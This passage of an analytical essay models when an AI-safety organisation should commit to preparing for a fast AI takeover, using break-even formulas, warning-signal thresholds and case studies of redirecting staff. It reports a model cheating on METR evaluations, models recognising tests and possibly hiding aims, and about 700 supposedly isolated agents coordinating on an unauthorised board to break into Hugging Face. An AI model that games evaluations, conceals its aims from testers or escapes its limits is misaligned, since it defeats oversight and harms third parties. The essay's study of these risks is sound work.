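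The example also assumes that the organisation is stuck with its first choice. Suppose it could switch after finding out that it had picked the wrong agenda, and still get 7. Choosing now would then give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, which is better than waiting for certain knowledge. An organisation whose people can easily change direction therefore has more reason to start work now, because it loses little by guessing wrong.

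Waiting can do permanent harm as well. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where a government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions but also can't reverse the warming that happens while it waits.

There isn't much evidence about how large option value is in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the ordinary values people placed on the forests mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average. We can't infer much about AI from either study, but the Costa Rican one suggests that a board could spend months refining its estimate of option value while its plan has a bigger mistake elsewhere.

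### When to commit to preparing for a fast takeover

The following model is an illustration, like the 40-person organisation, and doesn't come from the economics literature. There are two possible worlds, one with a fast takeover and one in which the danger develops more slowly. The first has probability *p*. In each world, the most the organisation could achieve is worth 1. It can commit all its effort to preparing for a fast takeover, or it can stay flexible and switch if it gets a warning. The result depends on four quantities:

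- *r* is carry-over, the share of the fast-takeover work that keeps its value if the danger turns out to be slow.
- *q* is the chance that a telling signal arrives in time.
- *m* is the share of effort that the organisation can move in time.
- *b* is the chance that it carries out the response it agreed on.

If the organisation commits, it gets 1 in the fast world and *r* in the slow one:

value of committing = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

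If it stays flexible, it gets the full value of 1 in the slow world. In a fast takeover its effort helps only if the signal arrives, people can move, and the organisation actually moves them:

value of staying flexible = *p* × *q* × *m* × *b* + (1 − *p*)

Committing gains 1 − *qmb* in the fast world and loses 1 − *r* in the slow one. It is the better plan when *p*(1 − *qmb*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

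*p*\* = (1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *qmb*)]

The organisation should commit if it thinks a fast takeover is more likely than *p*\*, and stay flexible otherwise.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *m* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.7. Each is at least 0.5, but their product is only 0.21, so a flexible organisation would achieve about a fifth of what it could have achieved in a fast takeover. If *r* is 0.6, the break-even probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.79), or about 0.34. The table shows the break-even probability for other guesses.

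| Carry-over (*r*) | *q* = 0.5, *m* = 0.6, *b* = 0.7 | All three 0.8 | All three 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeover at one in four should stay flexible in eight of these nine cases, all except the one where carry-over is high and the organisation would respond badly to a warning. Someone who puts the chance at one in two should commit in six of the nine.

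Because *q*, *m* and *b* multiply, improving one of them doesn't help much while the others stay low. If the signal were certain to arrive in time but *m* and *b* stayed at 0.6 and 0.7, the break-even probability would rise only from 0.34 to 0.41. Funding excellent early-warning research would achieve little if the organisations receiving the warning couldn't move their staff.

Carry-over has a larger effect at these values. Raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the break-even probability by about six percentage points, whereas raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by about one. A board with limited time to improve its estimates should therefore first estimate how useful its fast-takeover work would be if no fast takeover happened.

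### Applying the model to the 40-person organisation

For a three-year plan, *p* should cover only fast takeovers that come soon enough for the plan to affect them. If one comes in 2045, the organisation or its successors will have had many chances to prepare. The board also can't infer *p* from a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, since an early date doesn't imply a fast takeover.

Suppose the board settles on 25%. With *m* at 0.6, about 13 of the 22 technical researchers could do useful work on monitoring software in time. But the signal might not come, or the executive director might not act on it. On average, the flexible plan would put the equivalent of fewer than five researchers on the problem during a fast takeover.

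Staying flexible is still the better plan if *r* is 0.6. It is worth 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75, or about 0.80, while committing is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. But the research director might argue that engineers who build monitoring software learn so much about AI companies that *r* is really 0.8. If she is right, committing is worth 0.85 and becomes the better plan, even though the estimated probability of a fast takeover hasn't changed.

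The model can also help with smaller decisions. One hedging action suggested earlier was for ten researchers to spend two days a month learning the monitoring code, which takes about 2.5% of the organisation's staff time. Suppose this raises *m* from 0.6 to 0.8. With *p* at 25%, the training slightly reduces the value of the flexible plan, because it uses staff time every month but helps only if a fast takeover comes, the signal arrives in time, and the organisation acts. The training becomes worthwhile when *p* is above about 28%, or above about 22% if the organisation is certain to act on the signal. A reliable trigger therefore makes it more worthwhile to train the people who would respond to it.

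The board also needs to check that it has the options it is counting on. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt fast-improving AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions doesn't automatically contain a real option. The planner needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes. A reserve that funders have restricted to one project doesn't give the board that right. If nobody has set a date for deciding how to use the money, the board could easily hold it without ever deciding.

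### Why a mixed plan might be better

In the model, each researcher adds as much value as the one before, so it is best to commit everyone or no one unless *p* is exactly at the break-even point. Real projects usually have diminishing returns. The first few engineers on a monitoring tool may produce something usable, while the twentieth improves it only slightly.

Suppose value rises with the square root of the work, so that four times as much work gives twice the value. *p* stays at 25% and the other quantities keep their original guesses, but *r* and *m* now apply to the amount of work. Leaving all 22 technical researchers flexible is worth 0.82, and committing them all is worth 0.83. The best plan commits about a third of them, or seven or eight people, and is worth 0.87. That number is close to the eight suggested earlier for monitoring software. The match is a coincidence, because the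 square root is an arbitrary choice, but the advantage of a split doesn't depend on this exact curve.

Nelson (1959) made a similar case in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He argued that the US Air Force should run several development projects side by side when it needed a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach would work best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the cost of the full system. By this reasoning, the 40-person organisation should try several monitoring methods as cheap prototypes before paying for a finished product.

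Early work may also produce information that the organisation couldn't get by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann use the example of oil off the California coast. A company that wants to know whether there is enough oil to sell probably has to drill exploratory wells, so the need for information is a reason to do some development. But scientists can usually study questions about environmental damage without drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought this second case was often more relevant to decisions about preserving land.

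In AI safety, an organisation can learn some things while it waits, such as how capable AI systems are, because an outside evaluator can measure that. But to find out whether a company will install outside software, someone may have to build a version and offer it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a pilot as a third choice alongside committing and waiting, since a company that only waits keeps its options but learns nothing about using AI in its own business.

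A pilot could be worthwhile even if it substantially reduces the value of both agendas. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between two agendas, trying both on a small scale takes away another tenth of their original value but makes the signal right 85% of the time instead of 70%. The right agenda is then worth 7 and the wrong one 1.4, so the plan's expected value is 0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × 1.4 = 6.16, slightly more than the 6.08 from waiting without a pilot and the 6 from choosing now. If the pilot raised the accuracy only to 80%, the expected value would be 5.88 and the pilot wouldn't be worth doing.

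Learning early isn't always best, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares possible dates for an AI developer to pause and concentrate on safety research. An early pause lets the developer use what it learns for longer. In the scenario the paper examines, the earliest pause is best if safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay fully useful for later models. The case for pausing later is that stronger models might help people do better safety research, and that later results have less time to go out of date. The 40-person organisation could likewise learn more from an experiment on 2028 models than from one on 2027 models.

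### Other ways the break-even point could move

The two worlds may not be equally important. If preventing a catastrophe is *w* times as valuable in the fast world as in the slow one, the formula becomes:

*p*\* = (1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *w*(1 − *qmb*)]

With the original guesses, doubling the stakes in the fast world lowers the break-even probability from 0.34 to 0.20. Forethought's estimates, which favour 2035 over 2027, suggest adjusting in the other direction. They compare dates rather than fast and slow routes, but if slow routes had a 50% advantage, the break-even probability would rise from 0.34 to 0.43.

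The same multiplier can represent how much other people are doing. If *w* were 10, the median guess that Cotton-Barratt collected when comparing early and late deadlines, the break-even probability would be about 5%. A disagreement about neglectedness could therefore matter more than any of the other numbers, although his growth model shows that the factor of ten could easily shrink.

The choice also depends on what other groups do next. If three larger organisations start building monitoring software in January, another team may add very little, and the 40-person organisation would do better to work on slower dangers. But if a company plans to work with only one outside supplier, an organisation that waits may lose the place to another. An AI developer that believes outside monitors have made its systems safe might also speed up development, which would use up some of the time the monitors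 had gained.

The model also understates the value of flexible plans in one respect, because it assumes that ordinary safety work is useless in a fast takeover unless the organisation redirects it. If work that isn't redirected keeps a fifth of its value in a fast takeover, the break-even probability rises from 0.34 to 0.39. False alarms have the opposite effect, because they send some of the organisation's effort to the wrong danger. If there is a 20% chance that a misleading signal appears in the slow world and the organisation responds to it as it would to a real one, the break-even probability falls to about 0.32.

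### Where the disagreement lies

People who agree about the chance of a fast takeover can still want different plans because they disagree about the other four quantities. Ord's 2014 case for building general-purpose capacity depends on a high *q* and a high *m*. His later doubts about learning the date in advance are a reason to lower *q*, unless the organisation can respond before it knows the date.

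Signposts and preset triggers are meant to raise *q* and *b*, and hedging actions to raise *m*. All of these efforts have to succeed, because a flexible plan fails in a fast takeover if the evidence comes late, the staff can't move, or the director decides to wait another month.

People who would commit early to fast-takeover scenarios expect *q* and *m* to be low, and some also expect *r* to be high. Forethought gives this some support. It thinks direct work on early scenarios would build a research community that could move to other problems if AI came later. But it also warns that something would be lost by postponing all work on later scenarios, which is a reason to keep *r* below 1.

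These beliefs can matter more than *p* does. If *q*, *m* and *b* are all 0.9 and *r* is 0.6, two board members who put the chance of a fast takeover at 20% and 55% should both vote to stay flexible. If *q* is zero, *m* and *b* make no difference, because the organisation will never get the signal that would make it move. The break-even probability is then about 0.29, so the board member who puts the chance at 55% should vote to commit.

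## Whether telling evidence arrives in time

In the model of the board's choice, *q* is the chance that a telling signal arrives in time. The signal has to appear early enough for the response to work and be much more likely under one threat model than another. Many signs meet only one of these conditions. Benchmark scores have been rising for years, but people who expect a fast takeover and people who expect a gradual loss of control both predicted that. An AI system that escaped its developer's data centre and resisted every attempt to shut it down would be much harder to misread, but by then it would be too late to begin a nine-month project.

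### How long an acceleration might last

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI fully automates the software side of AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. In the comments, one of them accepted that the limits on software efficiency are much more uncertain than their simulations assume. Allowing for that uncertainty would make very dramatic accelerations more likely.

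The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how long it would take to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. In it, Lifland gave a 30% chance of less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%, and he raised both figures partly because it leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. So even a co-author of *AI 2027* thought the transition would probably take more than a year.

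In August the group added the time needed to train a model before it can benefit from new algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that a simple model might miss.

Warning time would be shorter than these estimates, because people could lose control well before superintelligence arrives and someone has to notice that the takeoff has begun. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months, people lose control after eight, and evaluators need three months to confirm that AI has automated coding. The 40-person organisation would have five months left, enough to reassign researchers who already know the monitoring code. A new monitoring tool takes nine months to build, so it would be ready four months after people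 lost control.

An organisation that responds slowly needs a signpost that appears before the acceleration starts. But earlier signs are usually more ambiguous, since they also appear in futures where the danger develops slowly.

### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a sign should change someone's estimate:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if a fast takeover is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it isn't)

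Suppose the board gives a fast takeover a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. If it then sees a sign that is three times as likely when a fast takeover is coming as when one is not, the odds become 9 to 7, or about 56%.

Suppose 30 of 100 possible futures include a fast takeover and 70 do not. If the sign appears by the expected date in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it appears in 18 futures with a fast takeover and 14 without. Seeing it should therefore raise the estimated chance of a fast takeover from 30% to about 56% (18 out of 32). If the sign hasn't appeared by that date, 12 futures with a fast takeover and 56 without remain, so the estimate should fall to about 18%. Lowering the estimate is justified only if somebody was in a position to see the sign.

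Another sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 56% to about 79% if it were independent of the first. Results from two coding benchmarks wouldn't be independent, because a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

Most public evidence about AI is weaker than this. Suppose a clear speed-up in AI research would appear in 90% of futures with a fast takeover and in 60% of other futures. Seeing it should raise the board's estimate of a fast takeover only from 30% to about 39%, because faster research can also come before a gradual loss of control.

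### Setting a threshold

Lowering a trigger's threshold makes it less likely to miss a real danger or catch it too late, but causes more false alarms.

The table uses the same 100 futures and a trigger based on how much AI research has sped up. Its numbers are invented. It assumes that a speed-up factor of 1.5 would appear in time in 90% of the fast futures but also in 70% of the slow ones. For a factor of 2, the figures are 80% and 30%, and for a factor of 3, they are 50% and 10%. The last three columns count each false alarm as one unit of loss.

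| Threshold | Fast takeovers missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | If it is 5 times as bad | If it is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 64 | 109 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 51 | 141 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 82 | 307 |

The best threshold depends on the action it triggers. Teaching ten researchers the monitoring code takes little effort, so the board can tolerate many false alarms and should set a low threshold. Stopping every project with more than a year to run is disruptive, so a higher threshold makes sense. The board could use 1.5 for the training and 3 for the stoppage.

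Measurement error makes this harder. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was nearly 2, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Even with access to the company's internal data, METR's evaluators couldn't be sure that the speed-up had passed the lowest threshold in the table.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

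Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI would make everyone agree it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

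Yudkowsky concluded that people need a fire alarm mainly to make leaving socially acceptable, which it does because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. AI produces plenty of surprising results, which are the equivalent of smoke, but anyone who reacts strongly to one risks looking foolish.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts would often fail to see a breakthrough coming, even their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky didn't count the inventors who saw success coming or expected it too soon.

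Ord, who expects the uncertainty about dates to last until events are upon us, also worries that fast progress could leave people without warnings. He told Wiblin that people learned to manage cars and guns through the limited harm that early versions did. If AI made five years of progress in one, it might skip the failures that would otherwise lead to regulation, and there would be less time to respond. If progress is gradual, he expects the threat to become visible, because leaders will be able to look at what existing systems can do.

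Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for governments than for small organisations. A government may not be able to act until many people agree that the danger is real, but the board of a 40-person organisation can decide in advance what counts as an alarm, and only its own members need to recognise it.

### What the trends have revealed so far

The optimistic case is that AI capabilities have risen along measurable trends. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It had already concluded that small improvements on the previous model were unlikely to let AI automate AI research or copy itself out of human control. It judged the new model to be such an improvement, in line with the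 trend.

Optimists hope that warnings will keep working this way. If each model is a small step beyond the last, evaluators can estimate how many steps remain and warn people before the dangerous step. The trend has continued for another year. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 15 times the 2025 figure, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

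A smooth trend can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a model's average error in training falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but its practical skills can appear abruptly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted would resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems before OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%.

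Nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous, either. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding. But the speed-up is also hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. It also cites an April survey of Anthropic staff in which the average answer was four times.

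### When a model outgrows the test

METR's measurements ran into trouble in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on its tasks. METR (2026) got a very different time horizon depending on how it counted the attempts involving cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
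| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would take about 16 months to go from 11.3 hours to 270, so the choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate by more than a year of progress. That difference is longer than any lead time in the 40-person organisation's table of triggers. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. This was reasonable, but evaluators can't detect a break from the trend by assuming that a model is on it, and such a break is what people worried about a fast takeover most need to detect.

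Kokotajlo had worried about a similar problem in December 2025, that METR would more or less give up measuring time horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost much more to build and to test on people. Nobody would then know whether progress was steady or exploding. METR has kept going so far. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but they also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

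METR's time horizon update includes longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results may be better evidence about a fast takeover than another coding score would be. In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest takeoffs usually require AI to keep getting better at research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments and learn from the results. Models that can't yet design a useful test may be some way from this. But Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. The two findings are compatible because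 P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, and training works best on such tasks.

Overall scores can hide this unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A planner worried about automated AI research would want to watch the software engineering score.

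Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a test as more test-like than a real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much more capable models have come out since.

If a model with hidden aims behaves well whenever it recognises a test, evaluators learn very little from its good behaviour. Suppose they give a model a 30% chance of having hidden aims, and that a model without them would pass the test 95% of the time. A pass should lower the estimate to about 8% if a model with hidden aims would pass only 20% of the time, but only to about 29% if recognising the test lets it pass 90% of the time.

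### Signs of acceleration inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. AI could take over a large share of research tasks without speeding up research by as much, because the remaining human tasks may still limit the overall pace. A trigger based on the share of research led by AI would therefore go off much earlier than one based on the speed of progress.

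METR's report followed on 5 November. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. METR also warned that the benchmark index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

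The timing is informative. METR started work on 12 August and published 12 weeks later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would have made about 23 weeks of old-pace progress in the meantime. METR's estimate was also higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

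METR saw the evidence because Anthropic invited it to, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR considered most useful. Another company might not let any outsiders see its evidence.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to emerge over the next year. He thought disputes about how to model a takeoff would matter more. METR's report is a partial exception. It found a speed-up before full automation and no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident about that. But the report couldn't show what will happen after full automation, which is where fast and slow forecasts mainly differ.

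People who follow AI closely read the same evidence in opposite ways. Zvi thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time and was surprised that others, such as Ryan Greenblatt, were surprised. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, he says, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

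Naam and METR don't directly contradict each other, because METR's figure is for Anthropic alone and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published enough detail. But the disagreement gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, because METR produced the strongest evidence of acceleration so far and well-informed people still don't agree on how alarmed to be.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

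From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

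This incident has some features of the fast takeover that some people fear. Without any human asking them to, hundreds of agents cooperated outside the limits their developer had set and attacked a real company to do better on a test. But METR found no plan to seize lasting power, and the attack didn't involve AI systems designing better successors. A developer that trained agents to score well at hacking might see this kind of behaviour whether or not a fast takeover was coming.

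The attack also had some features of a warning shot, the limited failure that Ord expects people to learn from if progress is gradual. It did harm on a scale people could investigate, and it became public within days. Someone who expects a gradual loss of control could add that a company was running more agents than its staff could supervise, which is likely to become common as firms hand more work to agents.

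The attack therefore seems to be weak evidence about the speed of a takeover. If it was 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeover as in one that isn't, it should raise a 30% estimate of a fast takeover to about 34%. It is much better evidence about how quickly developers detect that their agents are out of control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. METR's account of what the agents were trying to do came more than five weeks after that. Any plan that assumes a developer will notice within hours that its agents are out of control should be revised, whatever takeoff speed the planners expect.

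### The evidence dilemma

Governments still have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the evidence dilemma. Xavier points out that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and that the OECD doesn't think current evidence can rule out any of them.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong action can shrink as evidence accumulates. Border closures work best before a virus has spread widely, when officials know least about it. By the time they have good data, closing the border may achieve little. For example, a measure that would be 80% effective against a danger officials think is 40% likely has an expected effect of 0.32. If they wait until they are 90% sure, and the measure is only 20% effective by then, the expected effect is 0.18.

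The dilemma is less severe for dangers that have already done harm. Xavier recommends immediate safeguards against documented problems such as fraud, and monitoring with preset thresholds for dangers that are still emerging. But Kolt and colleagues found that major AI governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, provide ways to make changes but don't specify what information should prompt a change. They don't necessarily see this as a fault, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. It does mean that good evidence could reach a regulator in time without leading to a decision.

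### What would settle the question

Several kinds of evidence could show whether *q* is high or low. Independent evaluators could measure the pace of research at more than one company every few months, include unreleased models, and publish within weeks. A fast takeover would look less likely if the speed-up stayed near 2 through 2027 while AI led a growing share of the research, and more likely if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful. Evaluators would also need tests that models can't tell from real use.

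The most telling measurement would be whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, without additional chips. This happened in 38% of simulations in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model once AI had fully automated AI research. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. In the 17% of simulations at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*, each took no more than about 70% as long as the last.

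Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The second then takes 7.2 months in the median case and 4.2 in the aggressive case. In the aggressive case, an observer who started watching at full automation would need about ten months to see both doublings. If each doubling kept taking 70% as long as the last, all later doublings would take just under ten months in total. If confirming the measurement took three months, the 40-person organisation would have less than seven months left, and probably much less before people lost control. That might be enough time to move researchers who had already trained for the work, but not to build a new monitoring tool.

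## How quickly people and research can be redirected

Seven months is enough time to move money between projects, but probably not to build a research team from nothing. The earlier guess of 0.6 for *m*, the share of effort an organisation can move in time, was a single figure for all kinds of effort, although some resources can move within days and others take years.

### Money moves faster than people

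A board can reassign unrestricted money at a single meeting. New money sometimes arrives quickly too, but planners can't count on it. MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individuals gave $1.8 million, more than 70% of it in the last week of the year. A matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, short of the $6 million goal, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 asking for more. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

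The people who control computing power can reassign it in a day if they agree. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to solve AI alignment. According to MIRI's newsletter, the team's co-leader Jan Leike later said it had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He and the other co-leader left in May 2024, and the team broke up after about a year of work. Fortune (2024) names eight more people who had left the company by late August. One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, now studies automated alignment research at Anthropic, so their knowledge wasn't lost to the field, but OpenAI couldn't have rebuilt the team in seven months.

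Training programmes can be short. *Announcing* (2025), by yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, describes an AI governance fellowship that takes 40 hours a week for eight weeks. An organisation with seven months' warning could run a similar one, though fellows would finish with only one project's worth of experience. Hiring times vary more. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* reports a strong pool of candidates and suggests that money might be limiting hiring, though Forethought expects trained people to be scarce if AI comes very soon. MIRI needed most of a year to hire and train people for its new teams.

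Trust inside governments is probably the slowest to redirect, because officials trust particular people. MIRI (2025) says that its chief executive, president and governance researchers had handled most of its contact with policymakers. MIRI's impression was that these conversations were more productive than a year earlier. Any organisation would find it hard to hand such relationships to a new employee.

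### MIRI's move from research to policy

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to making such AI safe around 2003. After some years of building communities, it concentrated on theory from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

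MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. It began moving towards policy and communication in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. According to the announcement, MIRI's leaders had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and had been surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took warnings about AI after ChatGPT's release.

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring, training and setting up new teams, according to its end-of-year update. The most visible results came in 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book and the governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. By that December, the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The governance team was only beginning to move from broad questions to specifics, such as which laws a legislature could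 pass next.

The switch therefore took about two years to produce major results, and nearly five years passed between the admission that the old programme had failed and the book. An agreed fallback might have saved much of the time MIRI spent looking for a plan, but it couldn't have saved the year spent hiring. MIRI had time for a slow switch if its researchers' forecasts were right. In a poll of most of them in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

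MIRI also lost its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical research on how minds pursue goals and left at the end of June 2024. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it with separate funding, but decided it made more sense to part ways. A commenter who was helping the researchers find a new home wanted them to be ready in case AI could one day speed up their kind of work. At the time of the comment, they had no agreed leadership or agenda. One staff member had objected to the new strategy in the announcement itself, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

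MIRI kept its donors more easily than its leaders had feared. Of about 350 people who gave to its 2025 fundraiser, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the individual donations. MIRI doesn't report how many former donors didn't give.

### Dropping a method at Google DeepMind

Changing methods within a field should be much easier than changing fields. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. They use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each matches a concept people understand.

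In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that are trained directly on the model's internal activity and need little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

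Other results supported the decision. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the method's apparent successes with simpler tools, although two of the five researchers had also worked on DeepMind's test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

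There doesn't seem to be public data on how long DeepMind's researchers took to become productive on other projects. They probably adapted quickly, since anyone who can train a sparse autoencoder on a model's internal activity can also train a probe on it. More time may have been lost before the switch. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes sparse autoencoders as the field's hot topic for the previous year and a half, with few rigorous comparisons against simpler methods. Most studies measured things like how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity, not whether it helped with a useful task. An organisation that compares its favourite method with a simpler alternative in the first few months can change course before building a team around the method.

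### Moving 150 engineers at Anthropic

The fastest large switch was at Anthropic, where the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older controls couldn't handle.

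Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a while to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, two or three months later. Meanwhile, the company paused work on most new product features.

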